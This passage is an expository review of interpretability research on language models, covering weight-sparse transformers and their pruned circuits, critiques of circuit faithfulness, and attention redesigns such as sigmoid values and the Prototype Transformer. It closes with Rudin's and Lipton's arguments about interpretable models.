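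A dial that worked after training would probably have to change the attention scores directly, for example by subtracting an adjustable amount from the score of every token outside the block. The model would have to be trained with many settings of the dial for this to work. Diederich says future work should validate adjustment at inference.

He also says that the ultimate test of interpretability is whether experts can understand and trust the explanations. No one has tested this with experts yet. He proposes showing doctors or compliance officers the same model's attention at different settings and measuring what they understand. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that explanations can be plausible but unfaithful, so such a study would need to include some cases where the prediction did not depend on the highlighted block, and count how often the experts noticed.

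## Transformers trained with almost all weights set to zero

Diederich's penalties act only on attention. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) took nearly the opposite approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained models with almost all weights set to zero, but let the attention heads attend to any earlier token.

Setting almost all weights to zero is meant to discourage superposition. In an ordinary model, every unit is already connected to every entry of the residual stream, so spreading one concept over hundreds of units requires no extra connections. When connections are scarce, the model performs better if a concept has its own unit.

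### The training rule

The models are small transformers similar to GPT-2, most of them with 2,048 entries in the residual stream, and they learn from Python code that larger OpenAI models wrote. Each training step has two parts:

1. Update all the weights in the usual way.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the weights that are furthest from zero and set the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.

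The fraction starts at 100% and falls steadily over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

Suppose a matrix may keep two of its five weights, and an update leaves them at 0.9, −0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.05. The rule keeps the first two, which are furthest from zero, and sets the other three to zero. One of those three can return only if a single later update pushes it further from zero than a surviving weight. Gao and colleagues believe their method does not explore different sets of connections efficiently, and the difficulty of returning may be part of the reason.

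The models include one dense table that records which token tends to follow which, so the few nonzero weights elsewhere aren't needed to store common pairs. The activations are only mildly sparse, with about a quarter nonzero at most points in the network.

### Finding a circuit by pruning

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of some Python code. In one, it must choose `.add` or `+=` depending on whether a variable is a set or a string. In another, it must decide from a file's name whether the program should open the file for reading or writing.

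For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. A node in these circuits is a single neuron, a single channel of a query, key or value vector, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. These nodes are far smaller than the units of the circuit Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, which were whole attention heads with nearly 200,000 weights each.

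The pruning algorithm gives each node a number. It keeps nodes with positive numbers and freezes the others at their average activation over the training text. It then adjusts the numbers to reduce a combination of the task loss and the count of remaining nodes, much as Draye and colleagues trained their gates. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

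The same nodes have to work for every prompt in the task and at every position, unlike those in an attribution graph.

### Closing a quotation

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one. The model reads code in which a string opens with `("` or `('`, each a single token, and has to choose between `")` and `')`. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. The first MLP layer reads the vector of the opening token. One neuron detects a quotation mark and is positive for both kinds. Another classifies the mark and is positive for a double one and negative for a single one.
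2. A head in layer 10 builds its key from the detector, so the opening mark has a large key. The head's query at the last token is always the same positive number, so the head attends strongly to the opening mark.
3. The head takes its value from the classifier. It therefore copies a positive number to the last position if the string opened with a double mark, and a negative number if it opened with a single one.
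4. That number raises the score of the matching closing mark.

In a made-up example, the opening mark has a score of 6 and the 19 other tokens have scores of 0, so the mark gets a weight of 0.96. If the mark's value is 1 or −1 and the other values are 0, the head outputs 0.96 or −0.96. With 199 other tokens, the weight would fall to 0.67, but the output would still have the right sign.

This account covers where the head attends, why it attends there and what information it moves. In dense models, researchers needed separate methods for each.

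Gao and colleagues tested parts of the circuit on ordinary training text as well as on the task. On that text, replacing the query with a constant raised the loss by less than a fifth as much as removing the query did, so treating it as constant is a fair simplification. One node, which they singled out as unusually clean, was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Other nodes in the circuit also respond to unrelated things. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges connected to its two neurons and the head's two channels.

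### Counting brackets

In a second task, the model has to close a list with `]` if it is flat and `]]` if it is nested. Gao and colleagues traced this circuit in a different model, whose heads have an extra learned score in the softmax like the one in OpenAI's gpt-oss models. In simplified form it has 7 nodes and 4 edges:

1. The vector for `[` writes to three entries of the residual stream, which mark the token as an open bracket.
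2. A head in layer 2 adds these up in one value channel. Its query is almost zero, so it attends evenly to all tokens and outputs the average of the bracket signal over the whole text so far. The circuit uses this average as its measure of depth.
3. A head in layer 4 uses the average as its query. In a nested list the query is large enough for the real tokens to outscore the extra learned score, and the head writes a signal for `]]`. In a flat list the extra score takes nearly all the weight, and the head writes almost nothing.

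An average is a poor way to count open brackets because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the threshold is 0.07. In a text of 20 tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.10, so the model answers correctly. But two brackets in 40 tokens also give 0.05, so the model should wrongly close a nested list with a single bracket. An extra unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list should make the model wrongly close the list with two brackets, since two open brackets in 22 tokens give 0.09.

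Gao and colleagues triggered both errors. The unpruned model failed on long nested lists, and its failures closely followed the strength of the depth signal. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

This is some of the best evidence in the paper, because the researchers used the circuit to work out where to look for an error in the full model. The dense models' failures suggest that these models also average over the text. The failures could have another cause, though, since Gao and colleagues do not report tracing the circuit in the dense models.

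The bracket circuit is less tidy than the quotation circuit. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the simplified account leaves out 11 more attention channels and 48 neurons, with another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues manually removed parts that looked redundant and rescaled two activations to compensate. They say the circuit would be hard to trace for someone who didn't already know the task.

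The researchers worked out a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable named `current` is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the position of its initial value, and a later head matches that name and retrieves the type. The two heads work similarly to an induction head and its helper. Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day to work out, and the team had picked them because they looked simple.

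### How the circuits shrink

Circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller across the tasks than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Removing only the nodes in a task's circuit badly damaged the sparse model's performance on that task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

Gao and colleagues measure circuit size mainly by the number of edges. Some of the reduction is automatic, as with Draye and colleagues' link counts, because a dense circuit with the same number of nodes has far more edges. Dense models may also be less tangled than this comparison makes them appear. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the MLP neurons of ordinary models are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as sparse autoencoder features.

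Setting more weights to zero in a model of a given size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, since those weights can be placed among more possible connections and each neuron has fewer of them. More training data improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

Gao and colleagues also tried to reduce each node to two values, on and off, so that a reader would not have to explain how strongly it responds. This generally worked less well in models with fewer nonzero weights, though the results were noisy.

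So far, widening has not brought the same benefits to large models. Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as a limitation in November 2026.

### Compute

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Much of the difference arises because graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and the nonzero weights are scattered. On an H100, the units that multiply blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

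When fewer than about 1% of the weights are nonzero, skipping the zeros on the slower units does save time. But the training rule also has to compute updates for the zero weights, in case any become nonzero again, and the model is dense or nearly dense early in training. Gao and colleagues think training can be made more efficient, but that scattered nonzero weights can never run as efficiently as dense ones.

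The team therefore does not expect anyone to build leading models this way. In his post announcing the paper (2025), Leo Gao gives the main aim as a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, which might help researchers develop a general theory of how such systems think. A later note from the project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes having to train a special model as a downside the team accepts to get clean circuits.

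### Bridges to dense models

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside the dense one and connected the two with bridges. Before each attention layer and each MLP, an encoder translates the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder translates it back.

The bridges are trained to translate accurately between the dense and sparse models. Training also includes mixed runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. The output of these runs should match the dense model's predictions. Testing every possible mix of layers would take far too many runs, so each mixed run crosses only once. A bridged sparse model offers a readable version of the attention as well as the MLPs, whereas a transcoder replaces only the MLPs.

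In the first of two tests, the researchers gave a four-layer dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They found the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and shifted it towards its value for a single mark. They then used the bridge to translate that change and added the result to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.

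The other test used the fact that a colon follows `while True` in Python but a new line follows `return True`. Shifting a channel that indicates how the line began made the dense model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

These tests show that the bridge translates some of a channel's meaning. They are weaker evidence that the two models share a circuit, because the dense model could respond to the translated change even if it normally identifies the type of mark in another way. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

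### A replication that questions the pruning

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work on two-layer models trained on simple English stories. The main result mostly held. On two of three tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two did, and the difference was smaller. Drori measured circuit size in nodes instead of edges, so the sparse models' advantage is not just a result of counting edges.

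Drori then checked whether the small circuits reflect what the model does, and found four reasons for doubt.

Drori tested pruning on a nonsense task. The original task was to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "she", or with "he" after a male name. Drori changed the correct answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male names, a pattern no model would have learned. Pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, though it needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the original task.

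On the ordinary pronoun task, a head in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit contains no query or key nodes, so the same head spreads its attention evenly. The circuit still gets the right answer because pruning kept only value nodes that respond to names and hardly to anything else. A reader of this circuit would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need to find the name.

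Some nodes had different meanings in the pruned and full models. One node was negative for female names in the pruned model but positive for male names in the full one. Another detected questions in the pruned model, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not depend on whether the sentence was a question.

Pruned circuits can behave differently from the full model on new prompts. Drori pruned on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the two people always had opposite genders. A circuit can choose the right pronoun for these sentences by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender, and the full model got 81% of those sentences right. Drori ran the pruning 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that met the target loss. Many of them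 used the second method and got nearly all the same-gender sentences wrong.

The likely cause is that the pruning algorithm has thousands of nodes to choose from, so it can select a set whose removal pushes the output in whatever direction the task rewards. Normalisation makes this easier because transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before reading it. The stream is smaller after pruning, so the rescaling magnifies the few nodes that remain, and a node that barely affected the full model can then determine the answer.

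Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits would fail a stricter test, in which researchers replace the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other text. They still argued that freezing nodes at their averages was unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. The nonsense task is a good reason to doubt this, although Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead. Drori had switched to zeros because they gave smaller circuits, but later wrote that averages might have been more faithful, though they required about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name.

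The criticism also applies more strongly to some of Gao and colleagues' own results on circuits than to others. The bracket circuit correctly predicted errors in the unpruned model, which a product of pruning alone would be unlikely to do. The 16-fold figure is more vulnerable to it because the figure depends entirely on what the pruning algorithm counted as sufficient.

Drori limits the conclusion to the pruning algorithm and says the results are weak evidence about whether sparse training is promising. As a next step, Drori proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

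The first attempted fix was to hold the normalisation at the full model's scale. This made the circuits much larger. They generalised better to same-gender sentences in one model but worse in another.

A reader of Drori's post suggested a stronger remedy. An adversary would choose which nodes outside the circuit to remove to make the loss as high as possible, instead of removing all of them. A circuit that depends on a convenient combination of removals would then fail. The adversary would have to make one choice for a whole batch of texts, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in single texts.

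### Explaining single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single nonzero weights instead of task circuits. They tried to describe when each weight matters, across all the text a model might read.

They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules that might pick out those tokens. They tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, which had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and only where it didn't apply, which had to undo no more than 25%. A rule also could not apply to more than half of all tokens.

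For example, removing one weight from Gao and colleagues' model raised the loss by 0.00042. The rule "the token is `import` or `from`" accounted for essentially all of that increase.

The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights that scored reliably well over ten further samples of text:

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably, on ten samples |
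|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an earlier version for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, gave the figures for new text as 17 to 35% for the sparse models and 5 to 9% for the dense ones. The stricter test lowers all the figures but widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models. Drori's sparse model had about twice as many interpretable weights as the dense one on new text, and more than six times as many under the stricter test.

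This supports sparse training independently of the pruning that Drori criticised. It also shows how much detail a label for a whole neuron can leave out. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model seems to just detect numbers, but its nine input weights have separate rules, including rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

Most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable description, even in the best model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim include the zero weights when they conclude that the great majority of parameters have an explanation, which is true but not very informative. The rules also describe when a weight matters, but not what it does. They seldom involve more than two or three neighbouring tokens, and none expresses a condition like "inside an open string", which the quotation circuit has to track. The sampled weights came from the MLP layers, so the rates provide little evidence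 about the weights that control attention.

### Getting sparse parts from a finished model

Deleting small weights from an existing model would avoid the extra compute that sparse training needs. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested this by removing 70 to 90% of an image classifier's weights, and the circuits became slightly larger. Sparsity seems to help much more when a model has to learn with few connections than when connections are removed after training.

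In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrite a trained model's weights but keep its function. They approximate each weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. This adds a row of new units between A and B. Each unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, and researchers can remove the units one at a time.

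They did this to all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, then adjusted the remaining values with further training. For comparison, they trained a sparse model from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, about 27 million. The rewritten GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.44 using 20.6 million tokens, and the sparse model reached 3.45 using 2.9 billion.

The sparse model and the rewritten model had circuits of similar size on two of four tasks. On the other two, including the indirect-object task, removing the sparse model's circuits hardly hurt its performance or even improved it, so those circuits were not necessary. The rewritten model's circuits were necessary on all four tasks.

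This result is promising and required much less compute, but the comparison is not a fair test of Gao and colleagues' best models. Its sparse model kept about a third of its weights and had no limit on activations, while theirs kept as few as one in 1,000 weights.

The method also works on attention. In one head of GPT-2, the rewritten matrices closely reproduced the original attention pattern, and removing a single query unit sharply shifted the attention towards the first token. Yan and colleagues found this example by screening for strong interactions, so it may not be typical.

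In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) restrict activations instead of weights. Each MLP layer in their five-layer model has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active can fire at any token. For 14 of 15 test prompts, they found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that kept 95% of the probability of the correct next word. The median circuit had 12 neurons.

Those circuits need the same scrutiny as Drori's, because Korznikov and colleagues also set every neuron outside the circuit to zero and chose the neurons that best preserved the answer. The model uses ordinary dense attention, and the circuits contain only MLP neurons, so they do not explain what determines which tokens the heads attend to.

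## Attention rebuilt from nameable units

Sparse weights make single-concept units more likely, but researchers still have to search for those units after training. Two designs from 2026 assign the units a place in advance, in the part of the model that moves information between tokens. A design by Mark Oskin, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, changes the values that attention heads move. The Prototype Transformer, from researchers in Vienna and Oxford, replaces attention. Both designs aim for localist units and still let a token draw on every earlier token.

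### Values between 0 and 1

The entries of an ordinary value vector have no fixed scale. An entry of 3.2 means little by itself, because the output matrix can shrink it, enlarge it or combine it with others. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, passes each entry through a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

V = σ(XW_V)

Here X holds the token vectors, and W_V is the head's value matrix. Each entry, or channel, then acts as a detector that is near 1 when some feature is present at a token and near 0 when it is absent. The rest of the head stays the same, and the change adds no parameters.

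Suppose a channel for people has values of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.9 on the three words of "Anna lost her", and the attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 as before. The head outputs 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.73 on that channel, and a reader can see that most of it came from "Anna".

A Boolean variant splits the value matrix into two halves, which produce two sets of detectors, A and B. The value then consists of their combinations:

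V = [A × B, A × (1 − B)]

If A detects plurals and B detects nouns, a token that scores 0.9 on A and 0.8 on B scores 0.72 on "plural and noun" and 0.18 on "plural but not noun."

Oskin first tried to make the head's output readable by tying it to the vocabulary. Those heads stopped responding to the text and learned a constant output that reproduced how common each word is. The final design constrains only what a head detects, so a channel's name describes what activates it, not what the rest of the model does in response.

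### Selective channels and what they cost

A sigmoid still allows values like 0.5, which are hard to read as present or absent. Oskin uses at most two penalties during training. A sparsity penalty pushes every value towards 0, and a crispness penalty, v(1 − v), pushes each value towards 0 or 1, whichever is closer.

The models have 125 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads. Training is one pass through OpenWebText, about 8.9 billion tokens under the settings Oskin (2026) gives in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*. Oskin trained each design once.

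Oskin counts a channel as selective if its value is within 0.1 of 0 or 1 at more than half of the tokens and has a variance of at least 0.003. This test is lenient because a channel that is fully on at 4 tokens in 1,000 and off at the rest would pass, even if the tokens that turn it on had nothing in common.

The table covers models in which every head has the new values. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from its wider context, and BLiMP tests whether it assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones.

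| Model | Selective channels | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | | 25.4% | 109.4 | 80.7% |
| Sigmoid, sparsity penalty | 44% | 21.4% | 189.6 | 79.1% |
| Sigmoid, both penalties | 59% | 23.1% | 146.2 | 80.3% |
| Boolean, sparsity penalty | 60% | 24.7% | 129.6 | 80.5% |
| Boolean, crispness penalty | 56% | 23.7% | 144.4 | 80.4% |

Oskin describes quality as on a par with the ordinary model, apart from a loss in the sigmoid version. That is fair for grammar but overstates the results on LAMBADA, where perplexity was between 18% and 92% higher in all six fully converted models. All six were compared with the same single baseline run, which may have been unusually good, but the loss of quality looks real. Models with half of their heads converted mostly did about as well as the ordinary one.

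Converting nine of the 12 heads in each layer to sigmoid values made training fail. According to Oskin, the three ordinary heads had to represent everything the others could not. In two layers, the ordinary heads' outputs grew to more than 100 times the size of the others'.

### How far the names hold

Oskin named channels by looking at the tokens that activated them most. One channel in layer 6, which Oskin labeled "abstract concept", responds to "body", "mind", "love" and "idea". Another responds to "everyone", "users" and "politicians". About half of the selective channels had a clear theme. Some labels are loose, such as "domain/topic" for a channel that responds to "Health", "military", "generals" and "philosophy".

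A channel's strongest activations are a weak basis for naming it, because they leave out what it does on the rest of the text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested their rules for single weights on new text, and many failed. Oskin reports no comparable test for the channels.

A follow-up, *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026), explains why the crispness penalty can produce useless channels. If a channel has mean μ, its average penalty is

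average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance

A detector that is on at 10% of tokens has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.09, so its penalty is zero. A channel that is always off also has zero penalty and is easier to learn, so Oskin adds another penalty on any channel whose variance falls below 0.003.

With this or a related change to training, the share of selective attention channels reached 45 to 50%. But 0.003 is also the threshold for counting a channel as selective, so the training partly targeted the measure itself. Many channels are just above that threshold, and Oskin warns that the share can swing by tens of percentage points between snapshots of the same model.

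Selective channels are much more common than nameable ones. In the most readable model, 18 of the 72 heads in the later half had a channel with a clear meaning, and 15 of those fit one of seven categories, such as time or place names.

### Causal tests of Oskin's units

Oskin also built complete models that combine the Boolean attention with MLPs made from similar units. Most of the interventions were on the MLPs. Removing any single "A and B" unit barely changed the loss, but removing all such units raised it by 0.65 nats. The MLPs' computation is therefore spread over many units, even though each has an explicit logical form.

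The logical form can also be hard to interpret. One MLP unit promotes superlatives such as "most" and "best", but its form is "A but not B", where both A and B detect determiners (words like "the"). Oskin does not claim to understand why this works.

In another test, Oskin edited MLP units to promote a chosen word and measured the side effects at positions where the edited unit was off. These were 52 to 184 times smaller than for edits to an ordinary model in the later half of the network, but only 1.4 times smaller in the first three layers. Units that switched decisively between on and off had the smallest side effects. Units with nameable outputs tended to have larger ones, so a nameable output did not indicate that a unit was safe to edit.

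The best example involving attention is the prompt "The cat is much bigger", which the model continues with "than". This model was trained with an extra penalty that discourages units from being active together. A head that attends to "bigger" and two MLP units that respond to comparatives contribute most to the prediction. By Oskin's measure, the contributions are spread over about 15 components, compared with about 1,200 in an ordinary model. The explanation is much shorter, but it comes from adding up contributions, not from removing components to see what changes. For another prompt, "They will never", the contributions were spread over hundreds of components.

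Oskin reports no experiment that removes a named attention channel and checks whether the model loses what the name describes, so the names are untested hypotheses. The evidence on the MLPs is stronger.

### What moved and where it came from

Oskin treats attention weights as already readable and tries to explain only the values. This is useful because heatmaps don't show them. But a channel in a late layer can respond to information that earlier layers copied from many words back, so a reader has to trace that information through those layers.

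Those layers are the least readable. In the complete models, 64 to 69% of attention channels were nearly constant, mostly in the first half of the network. Oskin regards these channels as dead, but a channel with a variance just under 0.003 can still typically vary by about 0.05, and the unconstrained output matrix could amplify that variation. Ablating these channels would show whether they carry any information.

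### Prototypes as communication channels

Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, remove the queries and keys that let one token seek out another. Each layer instead has 32 prototypes, which are learned vectors, and each prototype controls one channel. Tokens communicate in four steps:

1. Each token's vector is compared with all 32 prototypes. A softmax turns the results into writing shares that add up to 1.
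2. Each channel keeps a running average of the tokens' values, weighted by their writing shares. Older tokens count for less.
3. The current token compares a transformed version of its vector with the prototypes, which gives it a reading share for each channel.
4. The layer averages the channels by these reading shares, applies an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

For token i, the content of channel k is

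cᵢₖ = Σⱼ βₖⁱ⁻ʲ wⱼₖ V(xⱼ) / Σⱼ βₖⁱ⁻ʲ wⱼₖ

where j runs over the earlier tokens, w is the writing share and β, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the channel forgets.

Suppose "Anna", "lost" and "her" write to a channel with shares of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, and β is 0.5. The next token is one step from "her", two from "lost" and three from "Anna", so their weights are 0.25, 0.05 and 0.1. Dividing these weights by their total of 0.4 gives a channel made up of 62.5% "her", 12.5% "lost" and 25% "Anna".

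A later token can select this channel but cannot select "Anna" over "her" within it. If "Mary" and "John" both write mainly to a channel for names, their values blend. Yordanov and colleagues argue that this blending pushes each channel to specialise in one kind of content.

The Prototype Transformer only has to update 32 running averages for each new token, so its total computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. In the paper's tests, an ordinary transformer was still about 2.6 times as fast at 2,048 tokens, but the Prototype Transformer matched its speed at about 32,000 tokens and was about three times as fast at 131,000.

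The formula also partly shows where information came from. Multiplying a token's reading share for a channel by each earlier token's share of that channel gives the equivalent of an attention weight. Every earlier token gets some weight, so the pattern is dense. The forgetting rate adds soft positional locality, and three quarters of the prototypes the researchers analysed lose half of a token's weight within 13.4 tokens. But as in an ordinary transformer, each position mixes in more information from other positions with each layer. The first two layers also blend the values of five neighbouring tokens before writing them.

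### Testing the "woman" prototype

To name the prototypes, Yordanov and colleagues collected the ten text passages that activated each one most. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to find a common theme in the passages and score how clearly it stood out, from 1 to 10. Prototypes averaged 6.5, against 5.9 for the better of two sets of sparse autoencoder features from an ordinary transformer, 5.0 for that transformer's attention heads and 3.2 for random passages.

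The advantage over the autoencoder is modest. For both, the theme appeared in 7.9 of the ten passages on average. GPT-5.1 found a theme in 4.0 of ten even among random passages, so these scores partly reflect the judge's tendency to find patterns.

Ten passages also give little evidence of how a prototype is typically used. Each token divides what it writes among 32 prototypes, which together must handle all the model's input text. So a prototype that responds most to mentions of women must also receive much unrelated input.

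Yordanov and colleagues did test some names causally. They blocked writing to a layer-9 prototype that was most active on sentences about women and girls, and did the same with one that responded to words like "man" and "boy". These are the relative changes in the probability of "women":

| Context before "women" | Original probability | "Female" prototype blocked | "Male" prototype blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
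| Inequalities in sport | 3.2% | −16.6% | +17.0% |
| Empowerment in science | 4.2% | +1.4% | +7.1% |
| Protection of rights | 13.5% | −2.3% | −1.0% |
| Equal opportunities | 10.1% | +3.5% | +2.2% |
| Effects of climate change | 11.9% | −1.7% | −2.6% |

The large drop in probability, from 3.2% to 2.7%, occurs in the sentence that had activated the "female" prototype most strongly. In the four new sentences, the effect is small, and the probability rises in some and falls in others. These results are weak evidence that the prototype represents women in general.

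Replacing a "New Zealand" prototype with random numbers lowered the probability of "Zealand" in all four test sentences, by 1 to 21%. Prototypes that responded to COVID-19 appeared in all three training runs the researchers compared, but blocking them had inconsistent effects. In one run, the probability of "COVID" fell by 22% in one sentence and rose by 27% in another.

Yordanov and colleagues call these edits "highly surgical" because perplexity usually changed by less than 1%. This result is less impressive because the edits did not reliably change the target word. The researchers also caution that the labels are approximations and that some prototypes have several meanings. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to a model's output instead and keeps the standard transformer for everything before it.

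### Quality at small scale

The largest Prototype Transformer has 12 layers and a residual stream of 512 entries, and its dataset contains 250 million tokens. Its perplexity was 29.5, compared with 25.8 for an ordinary transformer of the same depth and width. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the Prototype Transformer averaged 67.6 and the ordinary transformer averaged 71.6.

It did beat the ordinary transformer at writing text, according to a small Google model that compared their answers to 100 prompts. The difference in ratings corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. In the published samples, both models mostly repeat the same sentence, so this result is a poor guide to how larger versions would write.

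Longer texts are a bigger concern for the Prototype Transformer. In smaller models, its perplexity was 29% higher than the ordinary transformer's with a context of 1,024 tokens and 34% higher with 2,048. Doubling its width reduced the 34% gap to 13%, which suggests that its channels are too narrow for the information they have to hold.

The gap between Oskin's complete models and the ordinary model grew with more training. After one pass through the data, the two versions that Oskin trained further had LAMBADA perplexities within 6% of the ordinary model's. After a second pass, their perplexities were 21% and 26% higher, and both had fallen further behind on grammar. Oskin still calls this parity, because a real difference can't be distinguished from chance with one run of each model. Since both versions fell further behind on both measures, a disadvantage that grows with training seems at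 least as likely as chance.

Oskin leaves open whether the results would hold above 1 billion parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has nearly 1,000 times as many parameters as the models in these experiments.

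## The general argument for interpretable design and the replies to it

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail, parole and medical care, should rely on models that people can understand directly rather than on opaque models with explanations added afterwards.

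### Rudin's argument

In Rudin's usage, an explanation is a second model that approximates an opaque one. The argument has four premises:

1. An explanation cannot match the original everywhere. If it did, it would be an understandable model in its own right, and nobody would need the original.
2. People who rely on an imperfect explanation cannot tell which cases it gets wrong. One that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases.
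3. When a decision can keep someone in prison, a flawed or needlessly complicated model costs more than the extra work of building an understandable one.
4. Understandable models are often just as accurate.

Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models that are understandable in themselves. One proposed rule would prohibit deploying an opaque model for certain decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well.

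Even an explanation that always agrees with the original model can be unfaithful, because it may reach the same predictions from different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated its scores with a simple model that used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may instead rely only on facts such as age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data.

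Among the methods for language models, transcoders best fit Rudin's description of an explanation, because they are separate models that stand in for the MLPs. They are also imperfect substitutes, since using them without correction often changes the model's predictions. Rudin's argument is weaker against circuits that researchers find by patching, which describe the original model incompletely but can still be accurate about the parts they cover.

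Rudin's complaint about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a classifier's output, applies more directly to attention. In one example, the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Saliency maps show which parts of the image affect the output but not how the classifier uses them, and attention heatmaps have the same limitation.

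### Which data the accuracy claim covers

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a machine-learned list of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

The two had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organisers asked for an opaque model of credit default and an explanation of it. Rudin and colleagues instead entered an interpretable model, which performed as well as the opaque ones and won a prize.

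Rudin also suggests why such models might be common. A limited dataset often allows many different models to be about equally accurate, and Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set. The larger the set, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Rudin presents this as a theory that still needs support.

These examples all use tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. Rudin limits the claim mainly to data of this kind and says that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and speech, where the data are pixels and sound files. For images, Rudin cites networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, such as the head of a typical blue jay. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on.

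Language is more like images than like a table of arrest records, whose columns already hold meaningful features. Nothing in the input marks a word as the subject of a later verb, so the model has to work that out from context. The claim that interpretable models can match the accuracy of opaque ones therefore doesn't automatically apply to language, and the results so far are mostly against it. Weight-sparse models need far more compute than dense ones of similar ability, and the Prototype Transformer predicted text less well than an ordinary transformer.

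Most of these language models also aren't interpretable in Rudin's sense, because they don't provide their own explanations. Even in models built to be easier to interpret, Gao and colleagues had to work out each circuit themselves. Rudin's argument is therefore a good reason to use a short list of rules for bail decisions, but it gives much less support to any particular design for a language model, including Diederich's localist designs.

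### Understandable parts in a large system

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) had already questioned whether simple kinds of model are interpretable at all. Lipton distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning.

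A list of three rules is decomposable, meaning a person can read and understand each rule, and it is short enough to follow as a whole. A list of 10,000 rules may still be decomposable, but nobody could keep track of how all the rules interact. Lipton concludes that a very large linear model or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

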